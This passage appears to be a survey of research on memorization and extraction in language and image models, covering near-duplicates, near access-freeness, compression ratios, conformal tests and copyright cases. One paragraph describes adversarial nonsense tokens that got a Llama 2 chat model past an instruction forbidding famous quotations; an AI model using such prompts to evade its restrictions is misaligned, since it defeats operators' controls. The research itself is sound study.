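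*Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect with 1,000 models trained on questions and answers. Some answers appeared once, while others appeared in five versions, four of which had one token replaced at random. Counterfactual memorization, measured here as a reduction in loss, averaged 1.41 for the unique records and 0.50 for those with near-duplicates. Yet the records with near-duplicates were easier to extract. When the researchers prompted the models with the questions, a standard measure of similarity between the output and the true answer was five times as high for these records as for the unique ones (0.36 against 0.07).

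With five versions, the score was still above zero. Each model was trained on a random half of the records, so about one in 16 of the models trained without a given version also lacked the other four. The researchers could also detect the duplication by comparing every record's influence on the answer. For a unique record, the largest influence was about nine times the second largest, but with near-duplicates the ratio was only 1.3. A low score for one document is therefore weak evidence against memorization unless the investigator has also looked for other copies.

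### What to remove

The natural remedy is to remove the near-duplicates as well. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) shows how much this matters. It compared four conditions, in which the training data contained a news article, near-duplicates of it, both, or neither. A standard test for whether the article was in the training data had a false-positive rate of 1% when neither was present. When only near-duplicates were present, the test wrongly reported the article as present 99.7% of the time.

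Ordinary deduplication did not solve the problem. The researchers removed near-duplicates above a similarity threshold of 0.80 and retrained the model. The looser near-duplicates that remained still caused false reports in more than 90% of cases, though the test was set to allow only 5%. Paraphrases caused them in only 10%. For verbatim matches, thoroughly removing a text means removing loosely similar versions too, but paraphrases matter much less.

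On Wikipedia text, a test calibrated for the presence of near-duplicates could detect almost perfectly whether the training data also contained the exact passage. The exact copy therefore had its own effect on the model's probabilities, but that does not show that the model needed the copy to produce the passage.

Removing near-duplicates has a drawback for attribution because it ignores which text was copied from which. In *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, Cohen (2025) instead defines a procedure that removes the work and everything that "stems from" it in copyright terms, such as quotations and adaptations, but keeps whatever the work took from elsewhere.

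The Obama quotation in Ta-Nehisi Coates's book illustrates the difference. Nobody has retrained Llama to check, but Phi 4 could produce the passage without the book, so the likely results are clear:

| Removed from the training data | Question that the removal answers | Likely effect on the Obama passage |
|---|---|---|
| One copy of Coates's book | Did this copy matter, given all the others? | Model still produces it |
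| Every near-duplicate of the passage | Did the model need to see the passage somewhere? | Model no longer produces it |
| Everything that stems from the book | Did the output depend on the book, directly or through quotations? | Model still produces it, because the speech is older |
| All of Coates's writings | Did the output depend on anything he published? | Model still produces it |

The removal in the second row establishes that the model memorized a text, but not whose text it was. Experiments that withhold a text but leave its near-duplicates in place don't test for memorization, so Cooper and colleagues reject them as evidence against extraction. The removal in the third row comes closest to the legal idea of independent creation, but it is the hardest to carry out because it requires establishing which texts came from which.

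Removing everything by an author from the training data goes further than copyright requires. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, reject an artist's collected works as the unit of comparison, because an output influenced by the whole collection but by no single piece would not infringe. Copyright does not protect style, and removing an artist's works may not prevent a model from imitating it. In *Opt-In Art* (2024), an image generator with no earlier exposure to paintings learned to imitate artistic styles from a few examples, so a handful of overlooked pictures might be enough. Removing an author's works also leaves in place other people's quotations from them.

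### Prior-aware memorization

A cheaper method needs only the finished model and samples of text like its training data. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, split a training text into a prefix p and a continuation s. They count the text as memorized if it meets two conditions:

P(s | p) > m and P(s | p) / P(s) > n

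The first condition is that the model is likely enough to continue the prefix with s. The second is that s is much more likely after this prefix than after others. Averaging the probability of s after 5,000 prefixes drawn at random from the training data gives an estimate of P(s). "John Doe" may meet the first condition after "The murder was committed by" but fail the second, because it is a common placeholder name and may be fairly likely after other prefixes too.

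This removes stock phrases and famous names. In the largest of Meta's Llama and OPT models tested, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that passed the first condition failed the second. The method also avoids the problem of the thousand copies. The second half of a famous speech is likely after the first half and unlikely after a random web page, so the speech can count as memorized however many documents contain it. The method doesn't identify which document the model learned the speech from.

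The second condition can mislead in both directions. After "one, two, three, four", any competent model will continue "five, six, seven", and it will rarely do so after unrelated text, so the ratio is high even though the model is only counting. Conversely, a model may have memorized a passage so thoroughly that it produces the passage after unrelated prompts. That raises P(s) and lowers the ratio, so the passage could be mistaken for a common phrase.

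The threshold n is also somewhat arbitrary. Tiwari and colleagues set it by averaging the ratio over a dozen stock texts, such as "Thank you for your time and consideration", and they acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee a particular false-positive rate. Their main check compared the method with retraining for 50 passages ending in names and found a correlation of 0.71. When they retrained without a passage, they left other mentions of the name in the data. The check is reasonable support for using the method to rank suspicious passages, but it doesn't show that a model would have produced 55% to 90% of them without the training texts.

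### Near access-freeness

Vyas and colleagues turned the counterfactual comparison into a limit on what a model may produce. For each copyrighted work C, they take a "safe" model that had no access to C. In the strictest version of their standard, a model is k-near access-free if, for every work C, every prompt x and every output y,

p(y | x) ≤ 2ᵏ × safe_C(y | x).

With k = 10, the real model can be at most 1,024 times as likely as the safe model to produce any given output. If the safe model would write a particular poem by chance once in a trillion attempts, the real model can write it at most about once in a billion. When the prompt contains the poem and asks for a copy, both models will copy it, so the real model's copy does not violate the limit.

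Training a safe model for every work would be impractical, so Vyas and colleagues split the data into two parts, with each work in only one, and train a model on each. They then give every output the lower of the two models' probabilities and rescale these values to add up to one. If one model produces a memorized poem half the time and the other never does, the combined model never produces it.

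They tested a related method on an image generator. Copies of two chosen pictures made up about 2% of its training data, and the ordinary model visibly reproduced both. The protected version reproduced neither in 2,000 samples, although the data still contained the duplicates. In general, though, a work that appears in a thousand documents could require splitting the training data into 1,001 parts to ensure that one part lacks it. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) applies the idea as a language model generates text, limiting how far the model may diverge from a safe model at each step.

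### Cohen's objections and the clean-room definition

Cohen proves that near access-freeness can allow word-for-word copying. One weakness is that its limit applies to each prompt separately, so a model can reveal a little of its training data in every answer, and a user who asks enough questions can reconstruct all of it.

The other weakness is in the method of combining two models. Suppose the first model always answers a description of a certain children's book with the book's full text. The second model, which never saw the book, gives that text a probability of one in a trillion and spreads the rest over other outputs. The lower of the two models' probabilities is one in a trillion for the book's text and zero for everything else, so after rescaling, the text has a probability of 100%. The formula still holds for this prompt, but only with k at about 40, which is too large to offer any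 protection.

Cohen constructed these models for his proofs, and he accepts that near access-freeness may be useful in practice. Katherine Lee, A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann object that, legally, someone who copied a work cannot defend themselves by showing that they would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else. Cohen quotes this objection and largely accepts it. It also applies when duplicates cause a counterfactual score of zero. The score may correctly describe what would have happened without one document, but it does not show that the model created the passage independently.

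Cohen's own definition borrows from clean-room design, in which engineers receive a description of what a product must do but never see the product they are imitating. He imagines a user working with a model trained without anything that stems from a given work. The user is blameless if their chance of producing something substantially similar to the work in that setting is at most β, a small number. The training method meets the standard if a blameless user's chance of copying with the real model is at most κ. The definition covers the whole interaction, including repeated prompts and whatever the user already knows.

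He proves that differential privacy can provide this protection. Differentially private training uses randomness to limit the factor by which adding or removing one item can change the probability of any result. The proof requires a "golden" dataset, in which at most one item stems from each copyrighted work. Otherwise, the model could still learn a work from the remaining copies after one was removed, and the guarantee would fail.

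The guarantee is weak for large datasets. With 200,000 copyrighted works and a typical privacy setting (ε = 5), the real risk can be about 30 million times the clean-room risk. Someone writing a wedding toast who accepts a 10% risk of copying would need a clean-room risk of about three in a billion. Cohen gives one in a million, but his formula yields the smaller number. He thinks a careful user could keep the clean-room risk between one in a million and one in a billion, though nobody can check whether a particular user does.

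Cohen calls it hopeless to build a golden dataset large enough to train a general-purpose model from scratch. He considers a dataset of tens of thousands of items feasible, and that could be enough to adapt an existing model. He also proposes that when copying occurs, the model's provider should pay if the copied work appears too often in the training data. Experts for both sides could count the copies in the data without retraining the model.

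## How models reproduce text and images they were not trained on

Ken Ziyu Liu and colleagues ran the retraining experiment on fairly small models in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained models from scratch, deleted the passages that the models could complete word for word, and trained new models on the remaining data. The new models could still complete many of the deleted passages. Some of these completions were convergent generation. In other cases, the new model had learned the passage from slightly different copies that the deletion missed, and researchers disagree about what those cases show.

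### Removing passages and training again

The models had between about 300 million and 2.8 billion parameters and trained on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. The team gave the model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether greedy decoding produced the next 25 exactly. The model with 1.6 billion parameters completed 151,598 of these 50-token passages. The team then deleted every exact copy of those passages from the training data and trained a new model of the same size, which still completed about 61,000 of them, or 40%.

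An exact filter misses a copy with a single changed comma, so the team also tried stricter filters. These deleted any stretch of text that shared a run of 20, 10 or 5 tokens with one of the passages. The results for the same size of model were:

| What the filter deleted | Share of training data left | Share of passages still completed |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies of all 50 tokens | 99.95% | 40.1% |
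| Text sharing 20 tokens in a row | 99.4% | 8.0% |
| Text sharing 10 tokens in a row | 98.4% | 2.6% |
| Text sharing 5 tokens in a row | 69.1% | 1.1% |

Many runs of five tokens are ordinary phrases, which is why the strictest filter deleted almost a third of the training data. A model trained on that much less text will probably complete fewer passages of any kind, so the 1.1% may understate how often a normally trained model would complete such passages without having seen them.

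To find out where the surviving completions came from, the team picked six at random and searched the training data for texts that differed from them by fewer than 20 tokens. It found such texts for all six. One completion came from the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution. Some web pages print the amendment with "where in" for "wherein", or replace a few words with dots, and either change is enough to get past a filter that looks for exact matches.

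The sample was very small, at six passages, because the search took a lot of compute. The limit of 20 tokens in 50 is also loose. For one passage, a numbered list of maths problems, the search returned a numbered list of articles, which is clearly not a copy.

### Why models complete passages they never saw

Ken Liu's team also published about 20 random survivors for each filter. Many come from templates, which websites use to produce thousands of pages that differ only in a name or a date. On one genealogy site, the page about the Irish McSweeney family has the same questions about origin and coat of arms as the page about the English Ragsdales. A model trained on the other pages can complete the McSweeney page without having seen it. The model has memorized the template, so this isn't convergent generation, but naming the McSweeney page as the source would still be a false attribution.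 *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the search for memorized passages on OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, and many of the passages it found were also boilerplate, such as software licences.

Some templates also let the model copy from its prompt. Nine of the 20 sampled passages that remained after the ten-token filter came from a site that prints the title of a slide presentation twice, with a fixed phrase in between. The prompt contained the title, so the model could reproduce the passage by following the page format and copying the title.

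Lists and sequences are clearer cases of convergent generation. The text that remained after the strictest filter included the alphabet, the ten times table and a run of consecutive dates in December. A model that has learned to count or recite the alphabet will continue these correctly whether or not it has seen the particular page. A list of US presidents with their terms of office also remained. Continuing that list requires knowing the facts, but once the format is set there is only one correct continuation.

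Other facts have a single natural wording even outside a list. Huang, Yang and Potts describe an example on the Stanford AI Lab blog. They gave the open model Pythia 6.9B a line of clinical abbreviations ending with SGOT, a liver enzyme. The model correctly spelled out "serum glutamic oxaloacetic transaminase" and went on to a second enzyme in the same format. The exact output occurs only once in the training data. An earlier checkpoint, a version of the model saved before training reached that text, produced the same output, so the model could produce it without having memorized it from that single exposure.

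This rules out the one matching document as a necessary source. It doesn't rule out near-duplicates, because the researchers counted only exact matches, and the earlier checkpoint could have been trained on the same expansions with different punctuation. Testing a checkpoint is a substitute for retraining that takes less compute, but it is better for showing that a document wasn't needed than for showing that it was. If the earlier checkpoint had failed, it might have failed because it was a weaker model with less training.

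Huang, Yang and Potts avoid this problem by giving two copies of the same checkpoint the same amount of further training, with the text inserted at regular intervals into the data of only one. In these experiments, a model could reproduce a text word for word only after training on it repeatedly, which is a reason to doubt any apparent case of memorization from one exposure.

A model can also put a passage together from fragments. Ken Liu's team took recent texts of about 1,000 characters, including part of a *New York Times* article about the sprinter Noah Lyles, and created up to 2,000 damaged versions of each. They then gave existing models a little extra training on these versions. Even a model with 0.5 billion parameters recovered one of the texts word for word after about half of the tokens had been replaced with random ones. Models did less well when the texts were cut into overlapping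 chunks. Most failed with chunks of 25 tokens, and some succeeded with chunks of 100.

These outputs were not convergent generation either, because every fragment came from the text that the model went on to produce. They show that an output can depend entirely on a work even when a search of the training data for shared phrases finds nothing. The weaker result for chunks suggests that a model would have difficulty rebuilding a long article from short quotations scattered across the web, at least if no quotation covers much of the article.

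### Nearly identical pictures from separate training sets

Convergence in images usually happens because the output is typical of its category. The best-known experiment used diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures and make a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing it in steps.

In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) trained pairs of networks on non-overlapping sets of face photographs, then had both networks in each pair generate images from the same noise. With up to 100 photographs each, the networks produced near copies of their own training pictures. With 1,000 each, the outputs still resembled training pictures but were distorted in places. With 100,000 each, the two networks produced nearly the same face, and it no longer resembled the pictures in either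 training set.

Both networks received the same noise as input, and that noise largely determined which face came out. Two people using separate generators would normally start from different noise and get different faces. The experiment therefore shows that two models can produce matching pictures without sharing any training pictures, but it doesn't show how often two generators would produce the same picture by accident. It also compared the models' outputs with each other, whereas a copyright dispute compares an output with somebody's existing picture.

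Later work found limits to the agreement. *Diffusion models under low-noise regime* (2025) also trained two networks on separate sets of 100,000 faces and gave both the same noisy pictures to clean up. Their outputs agreed when the noise was heavy and diverged as it became lighter. The final, low-noise steps of generation settle the fine detail, so this suggests that detail depends on the particular training pictures even when the overall face does not. A match in fine detail should then be better evidence of copying than a match in pose or lighting.

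Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, use simple statistics to explain much of the agreement between diffusion models trained on different images. They trained two kinds of network on each of two separate sets of 30,000 small face pictures, and all four models produced similar images from the same noise. They then computed a prediction for each set from only its average picture and the way pixels vary together across its pictures. The two sets gave almost identical predictions, which also looked like the networks' outputs.

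As a check, they divided the pictures into two sets that differed in these statistics, and the networks then agreed much less. Outputs closer to the prediction were also more consistent between the two sets, but the correlation was only 0.24, so the simple statistics don't explain everything.

### Does producing a text prove that a model memorized it?

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) argue in *How much do language models memorize?* that a model can output text from its training data without having memorized it. Their example is a training text that asks for 2 to the power of 100 and gives the 31-digit answer. A model that outputs the answer may have memorized it or worked it out by arithmetic.

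They also point out that the right prompt can get a model to output almost any string. In an experiment that supports this, Cooper and colleagues searched for a prompt that would make Llama 2 13B likely to produce a sentence the basketball player Jalen Brunson said during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model's training had ended. They found a 22-token prompt for the 23-token sentence, but the prompt contained several of the sentence's own words.

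Morris and colleagues propose to measure memorization in bits, by comparing the model with a reference model that represents general knowledge of the language:

memorized bits = log₂ [ max(p_model, p_reference) / p_reference ]

Here p_model and p_reference are the probabilities that the two models give the text. If the reference model gives a text a probability of 2⁻²⁰⁰ and the model under test gives it 2⁻¹⁵⁰, the model under test has memorized 50 bits of the text. If both give it the same probability, the result is zero, as it should be for arithmetic that both models can do. One weakness is that the reference model they used for ordinary text was trained on a larger collection that included the same texts. If both models memorized a text, the measure would show little or no memorization.

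Morris and colleagues' main evidence comes from models they trained on web texts of 64 tokens each, after removing duplicates. They gave the models the first 32 tokens of a text and checked whether they produced the rest. With very small training sets, the models completed every training text. The success rate fell as the sets grew, but levelled off at almost exactly the models' success rate on 10,000 texts outside the training data. Morris and colleagues conclude that once a deduplicated dataset is large enough, general prediction explains all successful extraction.

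In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues object that neither this study nor the removal experiment filtered near-duplicates of training texts out of the texts it treated as unseen. If a supposedly unseen web page uses the same template as a hundred training pages, completing it reflects memorization. Such pages would raise the success rate on unseen texts and make memorization look like prediction.

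The same problem occurred in their own experiment with OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia. When they lengthened the continuations from ten tokens to 50, the model reproduced 0.74% of the training passages and only one of the 5,000 control passages, and that passage turned out to have been in the training data.

The objection appears right about most of the 40% of passages that the model still reproduced after exact copies were deleted from its training data, though the evidence is only six searches. Ken Liu's team would probably agree, since they reported the near-duplicates themselves and concluded that an exact match is a poor definition of what a model has trained on. The two groups differ mainly over whether to call such a passage "unseen".

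The objection is much weaker for the 1.1% that survived the strictest filter. If two 50-token passages share no run of five tokens, turning one into the other takes at least ten edits, twice the five that Cooper and colleagues allow for a near-verbatim copy of a book passage. A copy in capital letters could still pass the filter, because capitals change the tokens, but a model can produce the alphabet without such a copy in its training data.

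The objection's effect on Morris and colleagues' experiment depends on how many near-duplicates their unseen texts had. Their conclusion also goes beyond their result because equal average rates can hide a few memorized texts, and one of their own small models could reproduce a whole Japanese text from its first token. The evidence supports their warning against treating every completion as memorization, especially for short or formulaic text. But Ken Liu's team looked for completions that went beyond nearby texts and recognizable patterns, and found none.

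### Estimating how much of an overlap is copying

What we can infer from a large overlap between a model's outputs and its training data depends on how many of the possible valid outputs the training data contains. If it contains most of them, a large overlap is unavoidable. Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, studied this with strings of symbols generated by an artificial grammar. Because they had written the grammar, they could count every valid string and every valid piece of a string.

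They treat the model's output as a mixture. With probability *m* the model copies a piece from the training set, and otherwise it draws fairly from all the valid pieces. Let *f* be the share of valid pieces that the training set contains, which is also the chance that a fair draw lands in it. The overlap, meaning the share of outputs found in the training set, should then be

overlap = m + (1 − m)f.

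Solving for *m* gives

m = (overlap − f) / (1 − f).

Suppose the grammar allows 1,000 pieces and the training set contains 900 of them, so *f* is 0.90. If 91% of the model's outputs appear in the training set, *m* is (0.91 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.90), or 0.10. A model that copied only a tenth of the time would therefore be expected to produce a 91% overlap. By contrast, the researchers trained their models on 20,000 of about 6.4 billion valid whole strings, so a fair draw would land in the training set about three times in a million. For whole strings, an overlap of 10% would mean that almost exactly 10% of the outputs were copies.

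The estimate becomes unreliable when *f* is close to one. In the first example, raising *f* from 0.90 to 0.905 cuts the estimated copying from 10% to about 5%, and at 0.91 the estimate falls to zero. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the formula also counts any excess overlap as copying. A model that merely overuses common pieces will get a positive score, because common pieces are more likely to be in the training set. The researchers call the estimate conservative for this reason. That makes sense when the goal is to avoid missing memorization, but not when the estimate is used as evidence of copying, because it may be too high.

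A generic output can still be memorized. In the same experiments, the models memorized strings made of common pieces first, even when no training string occurred twice. Morris and colleagues, however, found that their language models memorized texts with rare words most strongly, so how ordinary an output looks is poor evidence for or against memorization.

Nobody can count all the valid sentences of English, but the completion rate on control passages can substitute for *f*. At a length of ten tokens, OLMo 2 32B completed 7.54% of its training passages and 1.84% of the controls. If the model always completes memorized passages and completes the others at the control rate, the same formula gives (0.0754 − 0.0184) / (1 − 0.0184), or about 5.8% of training passages memorized. This figure would be too low if the controls included near-duplicates of training text, because completing those from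 memory would raise the control rate.

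## When reproducing a training text is evidence of memorization

A completed passage is good evidence of memorization only if the model rarely completes comparable passages it was not trained on. The usual test, now called discoverable extraction, does not check this. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) defines a string as extractable if the model, prompted with the words that came before it in the training data, produces it exactly under greedy decoding. If the data contain "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model continues "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable.

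The main protection against coincidence is a minimum length. Researchers usually require at least 50 matching tokens, or about 37 English words (Cooper, 2026, *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*). This convention is sensible, but it has no stated false-positive rate, and it doesn't help when the prompt supplies the text.

Matched controls, which are texts known to be absent from the training data but otherwise comparable to the text under test, do offer that protection. The case for them is clearest with the prompts that told OLMo 2 to repeat a text. Cooper and colleagues measured rates of 70.1% for training passages and 70.6% for passages outside the training data, so someone who had tested only the training passages could have reported a 70% extraction rate.

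### The compression definition

Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, tried to exclude such cases by comparing the length of the output with the length of the prompt:

compression ratio = tokens in the text / tokens in the shortest prompt that produces it

"Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression" counts a training text as memorized if some prompt with fewer tokens than the text makes the model output it exactly. A prompt that says "repeat this" and then gives the text is longer than the text, so it does not count as evidence of memorization. To find short prompts, a program starts with five random tokens and keeps changing them to make the text more likely. If the model then outputs the text, the program tries again with one token fewer. If not, it adds five. The resulting prompts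 are usually gibberish.

Searching for a prompt that makes a model reproduce a text can find memorization that a direct request misses. Schwarzschild's team told a Llama 2 chat model not to give famous quotations, and it refused when asked for one. When they added a few nonsense tokens to the request, the model produced the quotation. The instruction had changed the model's behaviour without removing the quotation from its parameters.

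In control tests, Schwarzschild and colleagues never found a prompt shorter than the target for 100 random strings or for sentences from Associated Press articles published after the models' training. They concluded that the method was robust against false positives. But they ran these controls only on the Pythia models, while their case studies used Llama 2 and Phi-1.5. An ordinary news sentence is also a poor control for a famous quotation.

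Cooper and colleagues compared a more closely matched pair of quotations on Llama 2 13B. They found a 14-token prompt that produces the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's 17-token line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take", so the ratio of quotation length to prompt length is 1.21. Their prompt for a 23-token remark by Jalen Brunson from 2026, which Llama 2 cannot have memorized, gives a ratio of 1.05. A ratio above 1 is therefore not enough to show memorization.

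The counterexample supports only a narrow conclusion. In 11 of 16 runs of the original program, Cooper's team found that a prompt marked as successful did not produce the text. The team therefore used a looser criterion, an average probability of at least 0.9 per token (a geometric mean). Over 23 tokens, that guarantees only about a 9% chance of producing the whole remark. The Gretzky prompt, unlike the Brunson one, also didn't reuse words from its target. The experiment therefore shows that 1 is an unsafe threshold, but not that Llama 2 failed to memorize Gretzky's line. Finding a safe threshold would take many unseen quotations.

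### Five-word matches

A dispute over copyrighted books shows what can happen without matched controls. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), researchers fine-tuned three commercial-scale models (trained them further) on an author's novels. They then gave each model detailed summaries of passages from a book not used in the fine-tuning and asked it to write out each passage 100 times. They counted a word in the book as covered if it was part of a run of at least five words that matched the model's output. For Gillian Flynn's *Gone Girl*, coverage rose from 6.2% before fine-tuning to about 35% in all three models. For some books it reached 85% to 90%.

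Cooper published a critique after prospective plaintiffs asked about citing these results in copyright suits. Cooper argues that five words are too few and that the summaries supply much of the wording. In an invented example, the summary mentions Frodo, his companion Sam and a decision to go down to the marsh. A model could then write "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh" and match eight words of the book without having memorized any of it. The researchers discarded runs of five words that also appeared in the prompt, but this match would survive because the words are arranged differently in the summary.

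The researchers ran a control in which they fine-tuned the models on synthetic stories instead of novels. GPT-4o's coverage of Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale* was then 19.4%, which they described as "near-zero extraction". Cooper points out that the same figure in the main experiment would have counted as memorization of almost a fifth of the book. But the control can't show how much of the coverage is false, because GPT-4o may have memorized parts of the novel in its original training. Running the whole procedure on novels published after that training would give a much better answer.

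The longest matches are still evidence of memorization. The models sometimes produced hundreds of consecutive words of a book in a single output, up to about 460, and Cooper accepts these matches as genuine extraction. But the coverage percentages are unreliable. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, reported coverage was between 20% and 51%, although no single output matched more than 20 consecutive words of the passage it was meant to reproduce.

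### The conformal test

Earlier researchers often ran controls as an informal check. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues use them to set the threshold for a claim of memorization. Their method is a conformal test, a statistical test that ranks a new case among known ones. It has five steps:

1. Fix the model, the decoding procedure, the way of choosing prompts, the score and the highest acceptable false-positive rate. The score is usually the generation probability of a passage's continuation.
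2. Collect N controls, choosing them in the same way as the passage under test. They should have the same kind of source, format and length.
3. Score the passage and every control by the same procedure.
4. Calculate the p-value: p = (1 + number of controls scoring at least as high as the passage) / (N + 1).
5. Claim memorization if p is no higher than the chosen false-positive rate. Otherwise, make no claim.

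Suppose there are 19 controls and the acceptable false-positive rate is 10%. The three highest control scores are 0.020, 0.006 and 0.001. Three passages might then give these results:

| Passage | Score | Controls scoring at least as high | p-value | Claim memorization? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.150 | 0 | 1/20 = 5% | Yes |
| B | 0.010 | 1 | 2/20 = 10% | Yes |
| C | 0.004 | 2 | 3/20 = 15% | No |

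This means the score must be above 0.006, the second-highest control score. In general, it must exceed the K-th highest control score, where K is the acceptable false-positive rate times (N + 1), rounded down.

This limits false positives because a passage the model never saw is just like the controls. Its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so it has a 2/20, or 10%, chance of landing in the top two. This argument doesn't assume anything about how the scores are distributed, but it does require exchangeability, which means that if the passage were unseen, swapping it with any control would not change the probabilities.

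The 1 in the numerator counts the passage itself, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/(N + 1). The lowest false-positive rate anyone can claim is therefore 5% with 19 controls and about 0.02% with 5,000.

The guarantee also holds only on average over the sets of controls that the researchers might have drawn. For 5,000 independently drawn controls and a target of 0.1%, Cooper and colleagues calculate that the true rate will exceed the target for about 44% of possible sets. The uncertainty is modest, though, because the rate will be at most 0.18% for 95% of sets.

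The test needs no special rule for the "repeat this text" prompt. That prompt also raises the controls' scores, and therefore the threshold, so training passages no longer stand out. The same is true of optimized prompts, as long as the investigator runs the same search for every control.

Passing the test is evidence against mere prediction but, as with the Obama quotation in Coates's book, it doesn't identify the source.

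### Results on Wikipedia

In the Wikipedia experiment on OLMo 2 32B, the 5,000 training passages came from entries dated 2021 to 2023 and the 5,000 controls from entries dated 2024. Under greedy decoding, a continuation either matches or doesn't, so there is only one possible threshold. The false-positive floor below is (1 + number of controls the model completed) / 5,001, the lowest false-positive rate that can be established with these controls.

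| Length of continuation | Training passages completed | False-positive floor | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | about 4 |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | about 18 |

The model completes far fewer of the longer passages, but each success is much stronger evidence of memorization. The ratio of 18 is probably too low, because the one control the model completed was actually training text. When the model had to predict only one token, it was right for 65% of training passages and 58% of controls.

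Greedy decoding also discards information. It misses a memorized passage if the correct token is the model's second choice at even one point, and it can output text whose overall probability is very low. In an extreme example from the earlier study of books, Cooper and colleagues imagine a 50-token continuation whose first token has a probability of 99% and whose other 49 have a probability of 1% each. If each were still the most likely token at its position, greedy decoding would produce the passage every time, although the passage's overall probability is about 10⁻⁹⁸.

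A test that uses the probabilities themselves is more sensitive. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a ten-token continuation needed a probability above 0.95 to count as memorized, because the model assigned some of the controls probabilities close to 1. For a 50-token continuation, the threshold was only about 0.000009. After subtracting the false-positive rate, Cooper and colleagues estimate that the test detected memorization of 1.06% of the passages at ten tokens and 2.64% at 50.

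Larger models scored higher on this measure too. In a version of the experiment with a 1% false-positive rate, the share of passages showing memorization rose from 7.62% for the 7-billion-parameter model to 9.08% for the 13-billion and 11.38% for the 32-billion. Better prediction alone wouldn't explain the increase, since each model had its own threshold, set from the same controls.

### Four books and their controls

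A copyright dispute is usually about a particular book, not a random sample of passages, so Cooper's team examined four books in Llama 3.1's training data and paired each with a book that the same author published after the training data ended. As in their earlier study of books, they computed the probabilities of overlapping 50-token continuations throughout each book, this time from 50-token prompts. They set the threshold at the highest probability in the newer book, excluding quotations from older works, rounded up to the next power of ten.

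Coverage is the share of the older book's characters that fall in at least one continuation above the threshold. The results for Llama 3.1 70B were:

| Book in the training data | Newer book used as a control | Threshold | Coverage | Coverage with a threshold 100,000 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% | 46.4% |
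| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10⁻²⁴ | Almost none | Not reported |

These comparisons don't have a certified false-positive rate. Neighbouring continuations share most of their text, so thousands of them from one book are not thousands of independent controls. If the model had memorized neither book in a pair, and the books were equally long and equally predictable, the older book would still contain the most probable passage about half the time. A single continuation above the threshold, which is all Joseph Finder's thriller *Killer Instinct* had, is therefore no evidence of memorization. Coverage of two thirds of *The Da Vinci Code* is very strong evidence, especially since most of that coverage remains when the threshold is 100,000 times higher.

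Most of the memorized text would almost never appear in an output. If a passage has a probability of 10⁻²¹, a user would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95% chance of getting it at least once, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second. Within 100,000 attempts, a user could expect to get exact copies of passages covering only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code*, or 18.7% if up to five token edits are allowed in each passage.

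Cooper and colleagues therefore propose to call text "extractably memorized" only if it clears the threshold from the controls and a user could obtain it in a realistic number of attempts. How much text is extractable depends on the method as well as the model. They also used beam search, which keeps many promising continuations at once and takes about as much computation as 20 random attempts. It recovered exact text that 100,000 random attempts would probably have missed, covering 1.8% of the novel.

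### The label-swap test for images

Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, developed similar tests for image generators. Their test for a whole model needs three sets of pictures: the generator's outputs, its training pictures, and an equal number of real pictures that it didn't train on. A score measures how much more closely the outputs resemble the training pictures than the held-out ones. The researcher then shuffles the labels "training" and "held-out" at random, say 199 times, and recalculates the score after each shuffle:

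p = (1 + number of shuffles scoring at least as high as the real labels) / (1 + number of shuffles)

If no shuffle reaches the original score, p is 1/200, or 0.5%. As in the conformal test, when the held-out pictures are a random selection from the same pool as the training pictures, a generator that doesn't depend on its particular training pictures should not systematically favour them over the held-out ones.

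An older test for data copying instead checks whether the outputs are closer to the training pictures than the held-out pictures are. This can mislead, because a generator that produces only very typical pictures will be close to almost every real picture. Majhi and Bagchi simulated such a generator, which had no access to the training set. The older test indicated copying with very high confidence, while the label-swap test gave a p-value of 0.91.

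They then compared several scores on 29 generators of small pictures, taking 500 outputs from each. Four generators copied at least a fifth of the time, and every score detected all four. Another 24 copied essentially nothing: 13 made no copies, and the others made at most six. (The last generator fell in between, so they set it aside.) Many of the scores still flagged some of the 24:

| Score | Baseline | Flagged out of 24 |
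|---|---|---|
| Older data-copying score | Its original null hypothesis | 10 |
| Share of outputs whose nearest real picture is a training picture | Label swaps | 7 |
| Older data-copying score | Label swaps | 5 |
| Overlap with the training pictures at all distances | Label swaps | 2 |
| Overlap at near-duplicate distances only | Label swaps | 1 |
| Number of near-duplicates | Label swaps | 0 |

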